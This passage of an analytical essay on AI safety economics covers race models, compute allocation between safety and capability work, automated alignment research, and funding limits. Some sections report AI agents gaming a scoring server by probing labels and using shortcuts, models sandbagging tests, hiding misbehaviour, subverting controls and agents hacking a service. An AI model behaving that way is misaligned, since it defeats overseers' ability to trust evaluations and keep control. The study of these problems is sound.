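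Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would probably reduce the pressure to race, but it would also concentrate power in fewer companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a danger in itself. A public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed could also lead private firms to be more careful. A firm can help by committing to slower and safer development, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. The rivals have to believe the commitment, so it works much better if they can check it.

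Adding competitors doesn't always speed up deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait so it can learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them. Waiting seems more plausible for a cautious bank choosing a chatbot than for a frontier developer.

### When safer technology leads to more speed

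A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it is one of the main reasons to doubt that better safety research will make AI development safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager provide equations for working out how large the effect might be. In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

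Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of safety. Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute used for performance and safety, while β and α determine how much effect that compute has. A and B measure how productive each kind of research is. The important number is θ, which determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

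A research advance that doubles A doubles the odds of safety if developers change nothing else. If they respond by improving performance, they lose some or all of the gain. With safety compute unchanged, doubling performance cancels the whole gain when θ = 1, and a 41% improvement in performance is enough to cancel it when θ = 2.

In a simple case, risk compensation cancels about 44% of the gain in the odds of safety from the advance. The case has two identical developers, square-root returns to compute (α = β = 1/2) and θ = 1. Each can cause a disaster independently, and in a disaster they lose only the prize for winning. If the odds of safety are 9 to 1 for each, both put four times as much compute into performance as into safety. After the advance, that ratio rises to about 6.5 and the odds rise to about 14 to 1. If the developers had not changed their behaviour, the odds would have risen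 to 18 to 1. Each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 93.4%, instead of 94.7%.

In this case, developers who understand the advance never cancel out the whole safety gain through their response, but those who overestimate it can. If both developers believe the advance doubled A when it raised A by less than about 28%, their response leaves them less safe than before. Funders therefore have good reason to pay for checking whether safety techniques work, as well as for inventing them.

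Cheaper compute is riskier than a better safety technique because it also lowers the cost of performance. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if θ > α/β, where α and β are the returns to safety and performance compute, and θ measures how strongly performance increases risk. Multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). With square-root returns (α = β = 0.5) and θ = 1.5, four times as much compute cuts odds of 9 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1. With θ = 0.5, it raises them to about 12.7 to 1. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, so it isn't clear which case is closer to reality.

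Subsidising a single developer can improve safety, but the subsidy may have to be very large. If one developer's compute is cheap enough, its rivals can't compete, so it can concentrate on safety instead of speed. This assumes that the prize is fixed and that the developer gains nothing extra from having advanced AI sooner. Smaller subsidies can reduce safety. When θ was high, halving the price of compute for one developer made the outcome less safe than no subsidy.

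Subsidising the more cautious developer doesn't reliably improve safety. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidising the more worried one is usually safer, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only a little, the subsidy can reduce safety. When the developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often safer to subsidise the one that would lose less, because it is likely to sacrifice more safety than its rival would to keep up if it falls behind.

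Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of inputs, so the patterns are not mathematically proven. Developers in the model can also use subsidised compute for anything. A grant that pays only for safety research would be less risky, although a developer could still respond by moving some of its own compute from safety to performance.

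### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Gan models a single regulated developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and running models for customers. A larger share for safety research means a smaller share for at least one of the other two. At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed.

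Capability grows at the pace

φ(F)·(xK)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is when models have reached capability F. Better models speed up research, so φ rises tenfold over the period. The elasticity ε determines how much the pace depends on compute. Gan sets it at one half, so halving the research share multiplies the pace by 1/√2. Research then goes about 71% as fast, rather than half as fast. With a fixed stock of compute this would delay the end of the period by 7.5 months, but because compute keeps growing, the delay is only 4.1 months.

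Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Half of the learning, such as what a developer learns from studying models it has already released, needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the share of compute dedicated to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator can take the extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service for a while, but new capabilities arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, each new level of capability arrives later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it. However, customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when it reaches the end of the period.

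Gan compares these options after share moved from customers has already raised the safety share to 14.8%. Moving one more percentage point to safety from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days and reduces the danger 25% more than moving that point from customers would.

Whether that extra safety is worth the delay depends on how much of the compute that research frees at the end of the period customers can use. If they could immediately use all of it, their share would jump to 95%. Taking a point of compute from research would delay that jump, so customers would lose 68% more in services than if the point came from them directly. The extra 25% in safety doesn't make up for this, so the compute should come from customers. If they couldn't use any of the freed compute, their share would stay at 45%. They would then lose 6% less if the point came from research,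 which would also do more for safety, so capability research should give up compute too. The answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the period ends.

Demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply, which suggests that customers could use a lot of freed compute. But the answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is very large, taking away one percentage point barely slows capability research. Once the share exceeds about 64%, research should pay even if customers could use all the freed compute.

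Anthropic may already be past that point. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%. Even so, the 50% baseline may be too low for Anthropic, which would weaken the argument for making customers pay.

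### How far the extra safety compute lowers the risk

In the main comparison, the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI, under two assumptions about how dangerous full-speed development is.

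| Policy | If full-speed risk is 75% | If full-speed risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant safety share of 14.8%, paid for by customers | 58% | 16% |
| Most safety compute early, paid for by customers | 51% | 14% |
| Most safety compute early, capability research may pay too | 50% | 13% |

The last row assumes that customers can't use the freed compute. Cutting research helps most in that case, but it still adds less than one percentage point. The timing of safety research matters much more. In the second row, the developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually reduces the share to 5% by the halfway point to the final capability level. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less early on, when models are weaker and the developer has less compute to serve them with.

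Larger sacrifices lower the risk further. If customers can give up 34.5% of their services, the best early-safety plan that cuts only those services lowers a 75% risk to 36%. If the plan can also cut capability research, the risk falls to 34% when customers can use all the freed compute and 28% when they can't use any. Each additional cut to services hurts customers more than the last, so it makes sense to slow research as well.

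A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers an even more drastic plan, in which the developer waits for its compute to grow, repeats its planned capability research with a smaller share of the total, and puts all the spare compute into safety. This lowers the risk from 75% to 8% if safety research is as productive as the paper's limit allows. Customers would lose the whole value of the service for two years, or 13% of its value over five years.

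All these percentages follow from assumed risks. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% is a lower-risk case. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which implies that safety research is quite productive. If it were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the full-speed risk would be about 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it by barely one percentage point. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore an estimate of what the extra compute would achieve if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, not evidence that it does.

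### What spillovers change

Gan models capability spillovers by assuming that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research compute. With a constant safety share of 14.5%, this raises the risk only from 58.1% to 58.7%.

When safety research also improves the product, the more important effect is that customers get better models sooner, so the regulator can devote more compute to safety without exceeding the limit on lost services. A regulator who knew about this spillover could lower the risk to about 53%. One who had to fix the shares without knowing whether the spillover existed would miss out on more than five percentage points of safety. But not knowing how productive safety research is would reduce safety very little, because the best constant shares are nearly the same in either case.

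This favourable result depends on there being only one developer. Gan represents competition with a deadline that prevents any capability from arriving more than 12 months late, but the rival never reacts. In a real race, a safety technique that improved one company's model could push the others to hurry. Gan's model shows that capability spillovers aren't always a reason to avoid safety research, but not that they are harmless when companies compete.

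### When going faster lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting technological progress isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists, though people who want to slow AI often assume it is. If existing systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until a better safeguard arrives, waiting 20 years for the safeguard means an 18% total risk, while waiting 10 years means just under 10%. Faster progress also makes society richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

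Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological progress that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. If progress is below that rate, speeding it up both raises consumption and lowers risk. An earlier version of their paper (2024) specifies that this applies to accelerating technology in general. The argument for accelerating AI capabilities alone is much weaker, since that could bring the danger forward without bringing the safeguard forward.

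Gan uses a distinction between state risk and transition risk. State risk builds up as long as the world remains at a dangerous level of technology, so moving past that level faster reduces it. Transition risk comes from each new step, such as training a stronger model. If the danger of a step doesn't depend on how quickly developers take it, slowing down doesn't directly reduce transition risk, but safety researchers can use the extra time to make each step less dangerous.

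In Gan's baseline, slowing capability research slightly allows more time for learning, and the benefit of that time is more than five times the harm from longer exposure. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the harm exceeds the benefit, and slowing capability research on its own makes a catastrophe more likely. The benefit and harm are equal when safety research is about 16% as productive as in the baseline. Time and safety research are therefore complements in this model, so people who think safety research works well have more reason to slow AI down than people who think it achieves almost nothing.

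Whether to slow frontier AI depends mainly on whether safety knowledge will improve quickly during the extra time, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't settle the question. Anyone who expects capability research to become safer by itself, or expects attackers to catch up during a delay, might still prefer to go faster.

### When rivals can agree to go slower

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety progress comes from outside the firms at a constant speed g, which is below their top speed of 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove that risk immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

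The firms can race at top speed, or they can pace themselves so that capability never gets ahead of safety. Suppose a firm's profits rise at rate a with its own capability and fall at rate b with its rival's. If the risk is below (1 − g)(a − b), pacing can't last because racing is more profitable. If the risk is above (1 − g)a, it is no longer stable for both firms to race, since a leader would gain by slowing down at least briefly. Between these values either outcome is stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

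Faster safety research can lead firms to pace instead of race, because they no longer have to give up much growth to remain safe. Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and the disaster rate is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the firms race. At 80% of top speed, they may either race or pace. At 90%, only pacing is stable.

This is almost the opposite of the harm from risk compensation. The firms speed up when safety improves, but they don't get ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh still don't think faster safety progress is always enough. If the danger grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

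In the middle range both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced, a small loss but enough to stop a profit-seeking firm from trying. Pacing can last if each firm expects the other to race forever after any breach. An agreement helps by giving both firms the same expectation.

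The firms also need to know when somebody breaks the agreement. If firms can hide internal models until release, one can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. This is a strong argument for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised, because they could reveal a secret lead before the company releases the model.

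Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes a race more dangerous, which is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams run a single race, so a team that knows a rival is ahead mainly uses that knowledge to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and responding to each other, so they can also use information to punish a breach. This model is more realistic for now because frontier developers release models every few months and expect to keep doing so. The single-race model may become more realistic if a company thinks one more training run could give it a permanent lead.

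### The assumptions that divide the models

In all the race models, competition can lead developers to take more risk than they would choose together. The models' results differ much more on how well extra safety resources or slower development would fix this. The table lists the assumptions that matter most.

| Model | Who decides | Where safety comes from | When extra resources or a slowdown help least |
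|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Rival developers, once | Each developer's own compute | Safety gets much harder as performance rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rival firms, once | Each firm's own resources | Many firms are racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms, continuously | Steady progress outside the firms | The firms have little to fear from a disaster |
| Gan | One regulator | Dedicated compute and time | Safety research is unproductive |
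| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Society as a whole | New technology and greater wealth | Standing still is dangerous |

Unrestricted compute for a developer is the riskiest kind of support a funder can give, because the developer can use it to move faster. Public research on alignment or monitoring is closer to safety progress outside the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Every developer can use this research, so it gives none of them much of a lead. Risk compensation could still offset part of the benefit, especially if developers overestimate how well a new technique works.

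Another disagreement is about when the danger ends. Gan assumes that it ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that is still under human control can help align its successors. If the danger instead continued at full strength until safety research gradually reduced it, a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%. People who expect the danger to last will want a lasting slowdown or halt, while those who expect it to pass can reasonably spend most of the safety budget early.

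Like Jones's model, these models do not measure how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Gan would test the predictions by measuring this effect directly, along with research compute, customers' use of compute and the speed of capability progress. The effect on risk is the hardest of these to measure, and paper counts or benchmark scores would not be enough.

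## Experiments and field evidence on what extra money buys

Economic models have to assume how much safety a given budget produces. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether more resources produce better research results. In the clearest test so far, $18,000 of computing bought a lot of progress on one carefully chosen problem. Evidence about the whole field is much weaker. Safety research is short of experienced people and model access as well as money, and nobody has a good measure of how much safer it has made AI.

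### An experiment with automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published the experiment in which Claude-powered agents outperformed two human researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train models that are smarter than they are, whose answers they can't reliably judge. In the experiment, a small, weak model stood in for the people, and the agents had to find ways for a stronger model to learn from the weak model's unreliable judgements.

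The weak model looked at pairs of chatbot answers and labelled the one a person would probably prefer. A model about eight times as large then learned from these labels, many of which were wrong. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

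The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the training and shared their findings in a forum. A server scored their predictions. They ran for a combined 800 hours over five days, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap. The two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days.

The comparison favours the agents, which could invent new methods, while the two researchers only tuned four from earlier papers. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' time. At $160 an hour, their work would have cost about $18,000, roughly the same as the agents' computing. The agents therefore weren't obviously cheaper, but they got much further for similar money. Their computing bill leaves out the time people spent preparing the data and removing shortcuts.

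A little human guidance also made a large difference. Each agent started with a vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much as the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). That is less than 70% of the gap, so a few sentences of advice added around 30 percentage points. Paying for more agents would probably have helped less if they had all tried the same thing.

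### Whether the results transferred

The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they could tune their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on maths and coding tasks to check for this. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in maths but made the coding results worse.

They also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives higher scores for others, so the 97% method may never have been tested on the production system. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the large model's own judgements was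 too simple. One failed attempt doesn't show that the approach can't work at scale, but the 97% result came from two small models and may not carry over to a frontier model.

A follow-up came closer to practical alignment work. Anthropic asked Claude to fix ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original benchmark scores and perfect scores, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

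On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method also performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The most relevant test for frontier safety used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This is much better evidence that automated safety research can help with production models than the Sonnet 4 trial was. However, Anthropic didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers make many of their models more capable.

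### Problems without a clear score

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has one objective score, which most alignment problems lack. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model is hiding its goals has no list of correct answers to check against. If an agent tests the model and reports that it is honest, someone still has to work out whether the test would have caught a dishonest model.

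The agents cheated even with a clear score. On maths, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which worked. They also changed individual predictions and watched the score to learn the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. In the follow-up, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, but it may have missed others.

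Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from proposing and running experiments to designing good evaluations. AI doesn't seem ready to take over that job, since METR's staff found none of the models' own designs useful. Money for agents therefore buys the most where people have already built a test that is hard to game, so funders who want more automated safety research should pay for those tests too.

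Automation might eventually help with research that has no simple score. If agents found a supervision method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train AI to judge such research. Anthropic picked the problem partly for this reason. The drop from 97% on chat to 47% on coding suggests such a general method is still some way off.

### From scarce people to scarce compute

Anthropic's alignment researchers have more promising ideas than people to pursue them, according to Wen and colleagues. If agents can do more of the work, a funder can pay for more research without waiting for someone to finish a doctorate. At $22 an hour, an agent that ran nonstop for a year would cost about $193,000, comparable to one researcher's salary. That price comes from experiments on tiny models with training runs of under two hours, and experiments on frontier models would cost far more.

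A rough formula shows why compute becomes more important as agents do more of the work. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a version suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, including work done by AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. If AI multiplies labour by ten and compute stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5-fold. A tenfold gain also requires ten times as much compute. Each extra chip would also add about 3.5 times as much progress as before, because the team would have many more ideas to test.

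If safety research works in the same way, grants that pay only for people will buy less research than they could. A university group with excellent agents and few chips would soon have more experiments to run than its chips could handle, and a developer might have to raise safety's share of compute to get the full benefit of its faster researchers. But the formula describes AI research in general, and nobody has estimated those exponents for safety research. In some projects the limit may be how many results people can check, in which case more chips would only add to the backlog of unchecked results.

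### Whether capability research speeds up more

The strongest objection to paying for automation is that it may benefit capability research more, since that research has much more compute and usually clearer measures of success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Researchers can check these gains by timing the code, which is easier than checking a model's honesty.

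*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, especially if models try to hide misbehaviour. It recommends that companies track the automation of safety and capability research separately, using tests of AI on both kinds of task, staff surveys and randomised trials. Surveys are the easiest method but can be badly wrong. Kwa notes that in a METR trial in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them.

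Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how companies divide their compute, how researchers spend their time, and how many times AI systems try to subvert controls. They would also check past work for errors that reviewers missed. Automation can help with this oversight because agents keep detailed logs and can review one another's code, but it can also produce more work than anyone understands. A company that doubled its safety output while its checking fell behind might be no safer.

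METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the best outside evidence on how much automation is speeding up capability research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on Anthropic's main capability index was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

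METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that as AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company also had a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. He estimates that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share below half. If he is right, the extra compute caused much of the acceleration. METR's statement about training compute doesn't address this objection, because experiments are a different use of compute.

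Doubling overall progress also requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Kwa's formula implies about 3.5 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that training compute contributes part of the progress, so better algorithms have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the current figure may be around ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. These estimates differ too much to guide a budget, but they all suggest that a large gain in researchers' speed can produce a modest gain in overall progress.

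*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

The assessment doesn't settle whether safety research is keeping up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic reported that safety made up 12% of its AI-led research and 6% of its research compute in July. These figures may mean that safety teams rely heavily on agents, but they don't show how much the teams achieved.

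Developers would still automate capability research if funders refused to support automated safety research, so safety would probably fall further behind. The objection is more useful for deciding what to fund than whether to fund it. A good test for deception mostly helps people trying to reduce deception, while a general tool for running research agents helps everyone, including capability researchers.

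### When safety research improves the product

Pachocki gave training from human feedback as an example of alignment work that also advanced capabilities. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

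The trained models were also safer in some respects. When they had to answer from a supplied text, they made up information about half as often. They produced less toxic text when the instructions asked for respectful answers, but showed little improvement on bias. For the largest model, this training took less than 2% of the compute used in the original training. The gains were large for so little compute, but much of the improvement was in the product's usefulness.

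Whether the safety work increased capability also depends on how capability is measured. The trained models followed instructions better, which made them much more valuable to customers, but they did worse on some standard language tests until OpenAI mixed in some of the original training data.

Research that changes no model can also have spillovers. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small circuits that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used a test inspired by induction heads when designing H3, a more efficient kind of language model. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a model that matter, which is also useful to people trying to build better models.

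Funders can use Bostrom's argument about the order in which technologies arrive to judge spillovers. A project that brings a safeguard forward by six months and new capabilities forward by a week is worthwhile if the safeguard works. If a project brings both forward by three months, the safeguard protects against the same models as before, and everyone else has three months less to prepare. Nobody can measure these shifts with any confidence, and even the one-fifth spillover rate in Gan's model was an assumption.

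Securing model weights or testing for dangerous behaviour is less likely to have large spillovers into capabilities, because it does less to improve a product than a better training method does. Researchers can also limit spillovers by delaying publication of a result that would help capability teams, but this keeps it from other safety researchers too. I don't think there is a general rule for when to delay an interpretability finding that could help both groups.

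### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Spillovers also make it hard to tell what a safety benchmark measures. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of dozens of models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into a single capability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation. They then correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

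The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. For calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), the correlation depended heavily on the measure. One common score had a correlation above 0.9, because it also rewards getting more answers right, while another had only about 0.2. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation was close to −0.9, so more capable models looked less safe.

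A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as safety progress. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing and recommended benchmarks whose scores general capability doesn't predict.

Their method provides a useful warning, but it can't identify which research is worth funding. A hospital wants a model that gets facts right, even if accuracy rises with general capability. The high correlation between truthfulness and capability suggests only that ordinary capability research will deliver much of the improvement anyway. A particular technique might still make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and a comparison across dozens of models would not reveal this. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a test that gave random scores would also have one.

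A better design tests one model before and after changing it. Anthropic's follow-up experiment did this and rejected any method that reduced the model's general capabilities, but a method that increased them would have passed. Reporting capability gains alongside safety gains would be easy and would give funders at least a rough measure of spillovers.

### How much money the field can absorb

The number of grant applications suggests that many people want to do safety research. OpenAI received about 2,700 applications for a $10 million programme of alignment grants that closed in early 2024, and funded 50 of them. The UK's Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round. But applications take little effort to write, and the rejected ones may have been much weaker than those funded. To estimate what a larger budget would have bought, a funder would need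 to know how good the best rejected proposals were.

Employers can be short of staff even when they have many applicants, because new researchers need supervision. MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced mentors, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. A grant can fund another fellow within a few weeks, but a good mentor takes years to develop. Teaching also leaves mentors less time for their own research.

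Growth in hiring gives a rough idea of the limit. The number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 26% a year. At that rate, a field of about 600 people would add some 155 in the following year. If each cost $500,000, including overheads and a modest amount of compute, they would use about $78 million. The forecasts for the six large funders imply about $1.2 billion more giving in 2026 than in 2025. Some of that will go to policy, biosecurity and other work, but it can't all go to new researchers at the old rate of growth. Funders could pay higher salaries, which might draw people out of capability research but would also pay existing staff more for the same work. They could also buy compute. At $22 an hour, $1.2 billion would run about 6,200 agents all year, far more than 600 researchers could properly supervise.

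METR's work at Anthropic shows how few experienced evaluators there are. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, one of whom had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. Nonprofits compete for staff with the companies they evaluate, and those companies can usually pay more.

Model access is even harder to buy. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and a larger budget would not have given it the right to finish the compute check or publish the redacted evidence. Even the Anthropic Fellows programme, which produced the April experiment, uses open-weight models for all its projects. Testing a method on Sonnet 4 required Anthropic's own training system.

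Historical records don't show a simple link between funding and research either. A dataset of 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026 compares grants with counts of papers, and the two often peaked years apart. The number of papers on interpreting models' internal workings rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for the subject. In AI governance, by contrast, funding grew before publications did.

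Interpretability research cost more than the dataset shows, because the dataset counts only itemised grants. It misses what companies spent on their own teams, and Anthropic did much of the early work. A few large grants can also distort the timing. A single $30 million grant to OpenAI made up most of the jump in Open Philanthropy's safety funding in 2017. Newer events are also easier to find than old ones, which makes recent growth look faster. The data are a good reason not to judge a grant by the next year's papers, but they can't show how many papers the grant caused.

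### Measuring results in 2026

Safety researchers now have several ways to measure results. They can calculate how much of a benchmark gap a method closes, or use Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long, adversarial conversations to test for misbehaviour. Companies can count incidents in which AI systems evade controls. Anthropic has also proposed measuring how well people and monitoring systems oversee its agents' actions.

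The April experiment cost $18,000 and recovered 74 percentage points more of the gap than the human baseline, which works out to about $240 a point. That price applies only to one chat dataset and two small models. On Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, so the price per point can't be estimated reliably.

Credit is also hard to assign. In the follow-up, 98% of Claude's proposals for reducing sycophancy used one published technique. Claude improved it cheaply, but somebody else had paid for the original research. Counting only the cost of Claude's compute makes automated research look like a bargain, but including all the earlier work would make almost any new project look expensive.

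The larger difficulty is estimating avoided harm from test scores. Some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark covers them. A model may also behave well in a test and badly in use, and incident counts can rise because monitoring has improved. Nobody knows how much closing 85% of a deception gap in a small model lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and Jones's and Gan's models require that number as an input.

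Funders could learn more about what extra money buys by giving similar teams different budgets for people and compute, then scoring the teams' methods on hidden tests and larger models. This would measure only gains in test performance, but it would help a funder decide whether to spend the next $1 million on researchers, chips or better tests.

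## Expert surveys and funders' judgements on what to fund first

Nobody has compared research directions by giving them different budgets and measuring the results, so funders rely on judgement. Researchers who answered the most detailed survey preferred practical work on testing and monitoring AI systems, but Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went mainly to theory. These choices conflict less than they seem to, partly because the survey asked about sums much smaller than the grant.

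### How funders compare research directions

Philanthropists commonly judge a problem by its importance (how much good a solution would do), its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and its neglectedness (how little others spend on it). In AI safety they also have to ask whether companies would do the work anyway.

Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish as funding grows. An extra $5 million raises the budget of a $100 million field by 5%, but it doubles the budget of a $5 million field. It will probably achieve more in the smaller field, unless that field is small because nobody has a good idea.

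A grant can add less safety research than its size suggests if it replaces money a company had already planned to spend. Suppose a foundation gives $5 million for safety work on which a developer had planned to spend $3 million, and the developer then moves its $3 million to capability research. The grant adds only $2 million of safety research and has in effect paid for $3 million of capability research.

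Monitoring AI agents and alignment theory score very differently on these tests. Monitoring is clearly important after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and it is fairly tractable because researchers can plant misbehaviour and count how often a monitor catches it. But developers need monitors to sell agents, so they already pay for much of this work. Outside money is more useful where developers have a reason not to look for problems. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may gain from understating a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. It may therefore spend too little on detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

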